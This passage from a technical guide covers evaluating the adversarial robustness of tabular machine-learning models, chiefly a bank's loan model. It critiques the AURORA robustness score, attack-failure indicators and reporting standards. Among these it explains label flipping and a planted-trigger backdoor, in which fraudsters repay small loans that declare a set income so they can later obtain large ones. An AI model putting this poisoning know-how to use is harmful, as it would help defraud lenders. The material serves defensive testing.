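Reporting only the best of several copies inflates the result. The attack that Magara and colleagues started from was evaluated this way, using whichever copy agreed most with the target on the test records. They instead report the average over 20 copies for decision trees and 10 for forests. The bank's tester should also report an average, along with the query count and the fidelity of a copy that always predicts the most common answer. Fidelity measures agreement with the target, including its mistakes, while accuracy measures agreement with the correct answers. A rival lender may care only about accuracy, but an applicant planning an evasion attack needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the target.

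### Why gradient-based poisoning fails on trees

An optimised poisoning attack adds a record to the training data and adjusts it to do as much harm as possible. *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial from another security library, SecML, shows this for a support vector machine. The attack needs the training data, a separate validation set, limits on each value and a step size. It estimates how slightly changing the poisoned record would affect the trained model's error on the validation set, then changes the record in the direction that increases the error most.

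This works because a support vector machine changes gradually as a training record moves. With a decision tree, a small move usually leaves every split unchanged. Even if a threshold shifts slightly, a prediction changes only when the threshold passes a validation record, and then it changes abruptly. The tree's validation error therefore has no useful gradient.

Most of the poisoning attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) reference need a neural network or a model that supplies gradients, and one works only on support vector machines. The plain backdoor attack is the exception, and it suits the bank. The tester writes a function that adds a pattern to a record, and ART applies the function and changes the record's label.

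### Label flipping and planted triggers

Label flipping means changing the outcomes recorded for some of the training examples. Suppose a leaf of the bank's tree holds ten past borrowers and six of them defaulted, so the tree refuses anyone who reaches that leaf. If an insider changes two of the defaults to repayments, six of the ten now appear to have repaid, and the retrained tree approves the same applicants. The attack changes only the data, so it works in principle on any model that learns from labels.

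A trigger gives the attacker more control. A group of fraudsters could take out 20 small loans, each declaring a monthly income of 3,137 pounds and an unusual purpose, and repay them all. If the model learns that this combination predicts repayment, the group can later use it to get large loans it doesn't intend to repay. Every planted record is genuine and correctly labelled, so checking the records for errors wouldn't reveal the attack. The attack only works if the bank approves the small loans, because the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

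*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) describes a trigger that covers numeric and categorical columns together. The researchers convert categories to decimal numbers that keep enough information for the model to stay accurate, then use gradients to find one change that can be applied to any record. They report success rates of up to 100%, including on Google's Vertex AI service, and say that the attack got past four defences and common outlier checks. A tester still has to check whether a real applicant could produce the trigger.

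### Retraining the whole pipeline

The tester should add the poisoned records to the raw data, where the attacker could add them, and then rerun every step that produces the model. Poisoning the finished feature table would miss the effects of preprocessing, which can hinder or help the attacker. A cleaning step may delete the poisoned rows as duplicates, and rounding income to the nearest 100 pounds would turn 3,137 into 3,100 and spoil the trigger. But suppose the software replaces each job title with the past default rate for that job, and 10 of 40 dog groomers defaulted. Adding 40 false records of dog groomers who repaid cuts the rate from 25% to 12.5%, which changes the feature for every dog groomer who applies.

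*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) has a suitable design, although its data are images. It tests logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest at several poisoning rates, and measures both performance on clean data and the success rate of backdoors. For the bank, the backdoor success rate would be the share of applications it should refuse but approves once they carry the trigger.

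The tester also needs the same figure for a model trained on clean data. If the poisoned model approves 95% of these applications and the clean model approves 30%, the poisoning accounts for 65 percentage points. Without the comparison, a trigger that includes a high income could look like a successful backdoor when it is only an ordinary evasion attack. Results also vary between training runs, so the tester should repeat each one. Training ten models at each of five poisoning rates, and ten more on clean data, would take 60 runs, which is practical for most boosted trees.

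Tabular foundation models take less compute to test because they need no retraining, but they may also be easier to poison. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measures how much weight TabPFN gives to three poisoned rows. On one credit dataset, the rows received 55.7% of the weight when the prediction flipped and 7.3% when it did not.

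## Deciding whether the results can be trusted

Testers underestimate a model's robustness if they count impossible inputs, such as a renter with 1.5 children, as successful attacks. They can also overestimate it by treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness. For example, ZOO at its default settings usually fails on tree ensembles, however weak the model is.

### One detector with scores of 13 and 73

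In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present AURORA, an open-source tool that runs several attacks on a tabular model and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. They tested it on a CatBoost model that classifies network connections as harmless or as one of three kinds of attack. To keep the test manageable, they gave the model only four features: the bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. The model classified 99.3% of the 1,000 test records correctly.

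The tests used A2PM, which keeps to limits and category combinations seen in the data, along with the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO. The last three each ran both unchanged and with a final repair step, which rounds values that should be whole numbers and leaves exactly one entry on for each categorical feature. The table gives percentages. Its last column comes from targeted runs, which took 737 records the detector had classified as attacks and tried to make it classify them as harmless.

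| Attack | Predictions changed | Changed, adjusted for distance | Relative loss of accuracy | Attacks passed off as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 89.2 | 89.2 | 88.62 | 84.53 |
| Boundary Attack, repaired | 9.4 | 10.2 | 9.26 | 12.21 |
| HopSkipJump, repaired | 42.9 | 42.9 | 42.3 | 48.3 |
| ZOO, repaired | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boundary Attack, unchanged | 68.8 | 0.10 | 68.58 | 100 |
| HopSkipJump, unchanged | 81.8 | 0.12 | 81.07 | 100 |
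| ZOO, unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without modification, HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it treated the connection state as ordinary numbers. Some entries that should be 0 or 1 reached 247,739, so the records containing them couldn't describe real traffic.

AURORA discounts such results by distance. It combines the straight-line distance between the rescaled numeric features with the number of one-hot entries that changed. Its threshold for a plausible change is

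$$T = 2C + \sum_j |\text{median}(X_j)|,$$

where $C$ is the number of categorical features and $X_j$ holds the original values of numeric feature $j$. Switching from one category to another changes two entries, so the two categorical features contribute 4. The numeric features contribute 0.03, for a total of 4.03.

HopSkipJump's altered records had a distance of 147.22, which exceeds the threshold by 143.19. When the excess $x$ is larger than the threshold, AURORA multiplies the result by

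$$\frac{T}{20\,(x - T/2)} = \frac{4.03}{20 \times (143.19 - 2.015)} \approx 0.0014,$$

which cuts 81.8% to 0.12%.

The score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: attacks passed off as harmless and predictions changed, both adjusted for distance, and the relative loss of accuracy. The worst-case version uses the most effective attack for each. With A2PM and the repaired attacks, that gives

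$$100 - \frac{84.53 + 89.20 + 88.62}{3} \approx 13,$$

which AURORA labels "not robust". Averaging over the attacks instead gives 65, or "robust". With only the unchanged attacks, the same detector scores 73 in the worst case and 83 on average. Silva and colleagues warn that these last two scores show how poor testing can mislead a user.

### Problems with the score

The score rises when attacks produce impossible records because the adjustment counts those records almost as failed attacks. But an impossible record provides no evidence about whether the model is vulnerable. If every successful attack produced an impossible record, the test was inconclusive.

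The score of 73 is 100 − (0.14 + 0.12 + 81.07)/3. Nearly all of the deduction comes from the loss of accuracy (81.07), the only one of the three percentages that AURORA never adjusts. Applying the same factor to it would raise the score to about 99.9, even though A2PM fooled the detector on 89.2% of records.

Averaging also means that a vendor could improve a model's score by adding attacks that have no chance of working. The average of all the runs in the results table is about 66, close to the published 65. Leaving out ZOO, an attack that changed nothing, lowers the average to 54 and moves the detector from "robust" to "moderately robust".

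The distance threshold is a convention. Changing both categories gives a distance of exactly 4, so AURORA never penalises it, and AURORA reports a distance of 4.0 for the repaired HopSkipJump. Some combinations of those changes may be impossible. For example, TCP connections can end in a reset, but UDP has no reset message. AURORA doesn't check dependencies between features, and Silva and colleagues leave them to future work.

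Because the threshold uses medians, it also depends on how a column records a fact. Suppose the bank's typical applicant pays 98% of her rent on time. A column for the share paid on time adds 0.98 to the threshold, while a column for the share paid late adds only 0.02, even though the attacker can do the same things in both cases.

One of the published values seems to be wrong. The repaired Boundary Attack changed 9.4% of predictions, and the adjustment supposedly raised this to 10.2%. The accompanying breakdown supports 9.4%, with 94 changes in 1,000 records. The distance was below the threshold, so the adjustment should not have changed the figure. The error barely affects the score, but a tester should recalculate a few values by hand before relying on any tool's total.

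A changed prediction may be of no use to an intruder. In the same breakdown, 59 of the 94 changes were from an attack to a harmless connection, and only these would help someone evade the detector. Another 14 went the other way, and 21 confused one kind of attack with another.

In this test, A2PM's 84.53% is the best evidence of a weakness, but nobody sent the altered traffic over a network. An intruder can easily send extra bytes or slow the packets, but the state of a connection also depends on the machine at the other end. The result shows that the four-feature detector is fragile, though an intruder's actual success rate could be much lower.

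### Signs that an attack failed

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues describe six signs that a gradient attack has gone wrong. They tested the signs mainly on image models, but also on two malware detectors and a model that recognises spoken keywords. Most of the signs have a counterpart for other attacks, given in the last column.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do with a tree ensemble |
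|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | A step in the model that jumps | Expect this, and use an attack that needs no gradient |
| Tiny random changes alter the model's error a lot | Randomness in the model or a very uneven surface | Submit the same record twice, and average the answers if they differ |
| The attack reports failure although it succeeded at an earlier step | A fault in the attack code | Save every successful record along the way |
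| The error is still changing in the last few steps | Too few steps, or steps that are too small | Double the number of queries |
| The attack fools the surrogate but not the target | The surrogate leaves out part of the system | Improve the surrogate or query the target |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | The search is stuck | Start from an approved application or change the search |

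The last sign is especially useful because checking for it takes little knowledge of the model. The bank has approved applications on file, so an attack that may change every column by any amount should always be able to reach one of them. For this check, the tester has to relax the validity rules as well as the budget, because an applicant who can't alter her credit file may have no route to approval, however much the other columns change.

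Pintor and colleagues found the third row's fault in the projected gradient descent code of four popular libraries, including ART. The code returned the last input it tried, even when an earlier one had fooled the model.

Different libraries can also give very different results for nominally the same attack. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) measured how close 102 attacks came to the best results any of them achieved, using nine image networks and equal query limits. On CIFAR-10, APGD, an automatic variant of projected gradient descent, scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in ART. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of error function. The experiment doesn't cover decision trees or tabular data, but it is a good reason to repeat an important attack with a second library if one is available.

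When none of the six signs appears, a stronger attack may still exist, as Pintor and colleagues point out.

### Larger budgets and different kinds of attack

If more steps keep producing more successes, the tester stopped the attack too early. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) reports an image network whose robust accuracy was 48.7% against 5 steps of projected gradient descent, 43.7% against 10, 42.7% against 50 and 42.3% against 200. Stopping at 5 steps would have overstated its robustness by more than six percentage points. Accuracy barely fell between 50 and 200 steps, so further steps of this attack would add little, but a different attack might lower it further.

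Comparing attacks can reveal that one is failing. An attack with more information should normally do at least as well as one with less. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports an image model that kept 14.04% accuracy under a direct gradient attack but only 13.22% under an attack that used a surrogate model. The difference is small, but it suggests that the model's own gradients misled the direct attack.

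Comparing gradient-based attacks with gradient-free ones needs some care for tree models, where the gradient-free attacks should be stronger. A better check is to compare a label-only attack with a search through the model's leaves. The search should find input changes at least as small as those the attack finds.

AURORA's results contain another such inconsistency. When a targeted attack gets a record classified as a harmless connection, that would also count as a success for an untargeted attack, which only needs to change the prediction. But the repaired Boundary Attack changed 10.9% of all predictions when targeting "harmless" and only 9.4% when untargeted, so the untargeted search must have missed some successful attacks.

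*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends counting a record as vulnerable if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on applications 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on applications 31 to 60. The better attack has a success rate of 40%, but the combined rate is 60%. The attacks should also work in different ways, because two versions of gradient descent are likely to fail on the same records.

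Carlini and colleagues also warn that a model can pass every item on their checklist and still be weak. They think running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, and want the tester to look for anything in the particular model that could make an attack fail. In AURORA's test, only A2PM had settings chosen for the data, and the repaired attacks had further instructions about which columns were categories or whole numbers. Some of A2PM's advantage over HopSkipJump may therefore come from tuning.

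### Testing the attack on a known weak model

A tester can measure an attack's strength by planting a weakness and seeing whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this with neural networks. For each test image, they replace only the network's last layer, training the new one to give one answer for images well inside the permitted range of changes and another for sampled images at its edge. The edge images are then adversarial examples, and an attack that can't find any is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

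They also try random changes, using about as many queries as the attack. If random changes succeed as often as the attack, the planted weakness was too easy to find.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks on 11 of them failed. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

The idea works with any kind of attack, but the bank's tester has to plant the weakness differently. For example, the tester can add a few small trees to the boosted model that raise the score when an applicant changes both the loan's purpose and where she applies. If the increase is large enough, every refused applicant who can make both changes has a valid route to approval. Each change should also raise the score a little when made alone. Otherwise the attack has nothing to guide its search beyond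 guessing, so its failure would mean little.

The tester can also cut the model down to its first 20 trees. An exact search can then find every vulnerable record, and the tester can count how many of them the faster attack misses.

### Checking the successes

Successful attacks need a validity check that doesn't rely on the attack's own rules, because an error in shared rules would go undetected. AURORA's repair step and its distance adjustment both lack rules that link protocol to connection state, so neither would catch an impossible combination of protocol and state.

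As described, AURORA also penalises broken category rules only when the distance exceeds the threshold. In the nine-column loan record, changing a rented home to 60% rented and 40% owned alters two entries, which is within the threshold. The invalid record would therefore count as a full success.

The bank should have someone who didn't build the attack write the test for whether an altered application counts as a success, using the original application, the altered one and the bank's documents. Loan officers can then review a sample of the successful altered applications alongside unaltered ones.

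Attacks that make random choices also need several runs. Suppose five runs of HopSkipJump each succeed on 28% to 35% of applications, and 46% are vulnerable in at least one run. The tester should report both the range and the 46%, because the 46% applies to an attacker who makes five times as many queries. Silva and colleagues give a single figure for each attack, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. The 42.9% has a margin of about three percentage points either way from sampling error alone.

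### Found attacks, failed searches and proofs

A valid attack that works repeatedly on the deployed pipeline proves that the model has a weakness, but it doesn't show how many other applications are vulnerable.

A failed search is evidence of robustness only to the extent that it would have succeeded on a weak model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this as a formula, with language models in mind. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the attack succeeds if the model is weak, and $q_0$ the chance that it appears to succeed if the model is strong. After $n$ independent failures, the tester should multiply the odds that the model is weak by

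$$\left(\frac{1 - q_1}{1 - q_0}\right)^n.$$

Let $q_1$ be the chance that an attack succeeds on a weak model, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds on a strong one. If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, one failure cuts the odds that the model is weak to a ninth of what they were. If ZOO can't succeed on any tree ensemble, weak or strong, both chances are zero and its failure doesn't change the odds. The tester can get a rough estimate of $q_1$ from the planted weakness, but it is probably too high, since real weaknesses may be harder to find. Repeated runs of one attack aren't independent, because they tend to fail for the same reasons.

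Kaur's arithmetic also applies to random testing. If 1% of permitted edits got a refused application approved, 299 random edits would all fail only 5% of the time. So if all 299 fail, that is fairly good evidence that fewer than 1% of permitted edits work. But an attacker looks for the rare edits that do work. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a model failure that occurs once in a billion tries.

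Kaur finds that when the rate in question is 1%, a clean result on 520 tests carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is easy to misread because the comparison is between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. Those rates would produce about five and three failures in 520 tests, so even a single failure favours the lower rate. But if a bank wants to know whether an attack exists at all, one reproducible attack is enough to prove it.

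A proof shows that no permitted change to a record will fool the model, including changes that no attack has tried, but it covers only the records tested. If a solver proves that 1,000 randomly chosen applications are safe, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar applications are vulnerable. That figure is a statistical estimate, not a proof.

### Comparing success rates

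The same attack result can give several success rates, depending on which records the tester counts. Suppose a model classifies 700 of 1,000 records correctly, and an attack makes it get 350 of those wrong. The success rate is 50% if the tester counts only records that the model originally got right, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) does. It is 35% if the tester divides the 350 by all 1,000 records, and 65% if the tester also counts as successes the 300 records that the model already got wrong.

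The number of attempts matters as much. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study of attacks on language models in which a new method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 attempts at each request, and the older one had one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. Likewise, an applicant with a 20% chance of approval on each of three independent applications has a 49% chance of at least one approval, so a tester can't compare a rate per application with a rate per applicant.

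Errors in deciding what counts as a success can also create false differences. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the check accepts, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The measured rate will average

$$t\alpha + f(1 - \alpha).$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the check is 80% accurate on each. But the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the check makes different kinds of error on the two systems. A tester who knows $t$ and $f$ from a reviewed sample can estimate the true rate by subtracting $f$ from the measured rate and dividing the result by $t - f$.

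Comparisons between data types have all these problems at once. A2PM changed 89.2% of predictions about network records, while the stricter version of TextFooler changed the label on 5.3% to 14.8% of texts. These figures don't show that text models are more robust, because the looser version of TextFooler succeeded on 85% or more. There is also no common scale for a swapped word and a longer gap between packets, and the available attacks differ in strength.

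A fairer comparison would express the budgets in the same units. An insurer could measure the share of false claims that would be paid if a person had £50, two hours and three attempts to alter the photograph, the written account or the table of past claims. Even then, the result might reflect how good the attacks on each kind of data are. Comparing two versions of the same pipeline is usually more reliable, if the tester adapts the attacks to each version.

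### What the report should state

A report should separate what the model might do in the worst case from what a particular attacker could achieve. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, because secrecy often fails. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) object in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that few real attackers have unlimited access to an isolated model.

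Eykholt and colleagues give the example of a published attack on a system that detects improper access to hospital records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has the full detection model and accurate knowledge of other people's access requests. In a version with partial knowledge, the attacker still knows 30% of a week's requests, or about 24,700. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140. Someone with enough access to see 24,700 could probably bypass the detector altogether.

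The report can include both worst-case tests and tests of a realistic attacker, as long as it labels them clearly.

The table gives the minimum contents of a report, with invented entries for the bank.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System tested | Version 12 of the loan pipeline, from form to decision |
| Attacker | An applicant who wants approval, sees only the decision and may apply three times a year |
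| Records | 1,000 refused applications chosen at random from last year, all correctly refused |
| Accuracy before attack | 84% on all applications, 81% on those that the bank should refuse |
| Permitted changes | Six entries on the form, with rules from two loan officers |
| Attacks | Names, library versions, settings, query limits and number of runs |
| Checks on the attacks | Found 93% of planted weaknesses; doubling the queries added one percentage point |
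| Definition of success | The full pipeline approves the altered form, and the applicant is no more likely to repay |
| Results | 18% with three applications, 31% with unlimited queries, with margins of error |
| Validity review | Officers accepted 88 of 100 successful forms and 97 of 100 unaltered ones |
| Proofs | 540 records proved safe against changes to four numeric entries |
| Not tested | False documents, poisoning, and applicants who get help from bank staff |

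Without the last row, readers might assume that the model withstood attacks the report doesn't mention. The report should also list attacks that failed their own checks, because leaving them out hides gaps in the test and including them in the average makes the model look safer. If the bank can't publish the model, it can keep the altered applications and the code so that another assessor can repeat the test.

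### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025). They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The Act is meant to apply to all kinds of AI system, including those that use boosted trees instead of neural networks.

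*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act and links the article to adversarial inputs, model poisoning and the exploitation of model flaws, so a bank that tested only evasion would leave part of the article uncovered. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) also lists a duty to include information about robustness and cybersecurity, such as metrics, in the instructions for use, together with its limitations. Reporting only a score of 65 would be a poor way to meet that duty.

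It is harder to decide how much robustness is enough. *Lost in Vagueness* finds that the Act doesn't define robustness precisely enough and that it is uncertain how much detail the supporting standards will provide. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the article's requirements to practical checks. Its reliability checks include extreme loads, changes in the data and deliberately introduced faults. A system could pass all three and still be easy for an attacker to fool, because none of them involves a search for weak points.

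The NIST taxonomy covers attacks on models other than neural networks, such as linear spam filters. But Shapira and colleagues note that NIST's guidelines standardise terms and describe threats without ranking the risks for a particular system, so the bank has to decide which attacks matter most.

The title of the international ISO/IEC 24029 series refers to assessing the robustness of neural networks, so the bank can't assume that the series' methods suit gradient boosting. An assessor who cites the series for a tree ensemble should explain which parts apply and what replaced the rest.
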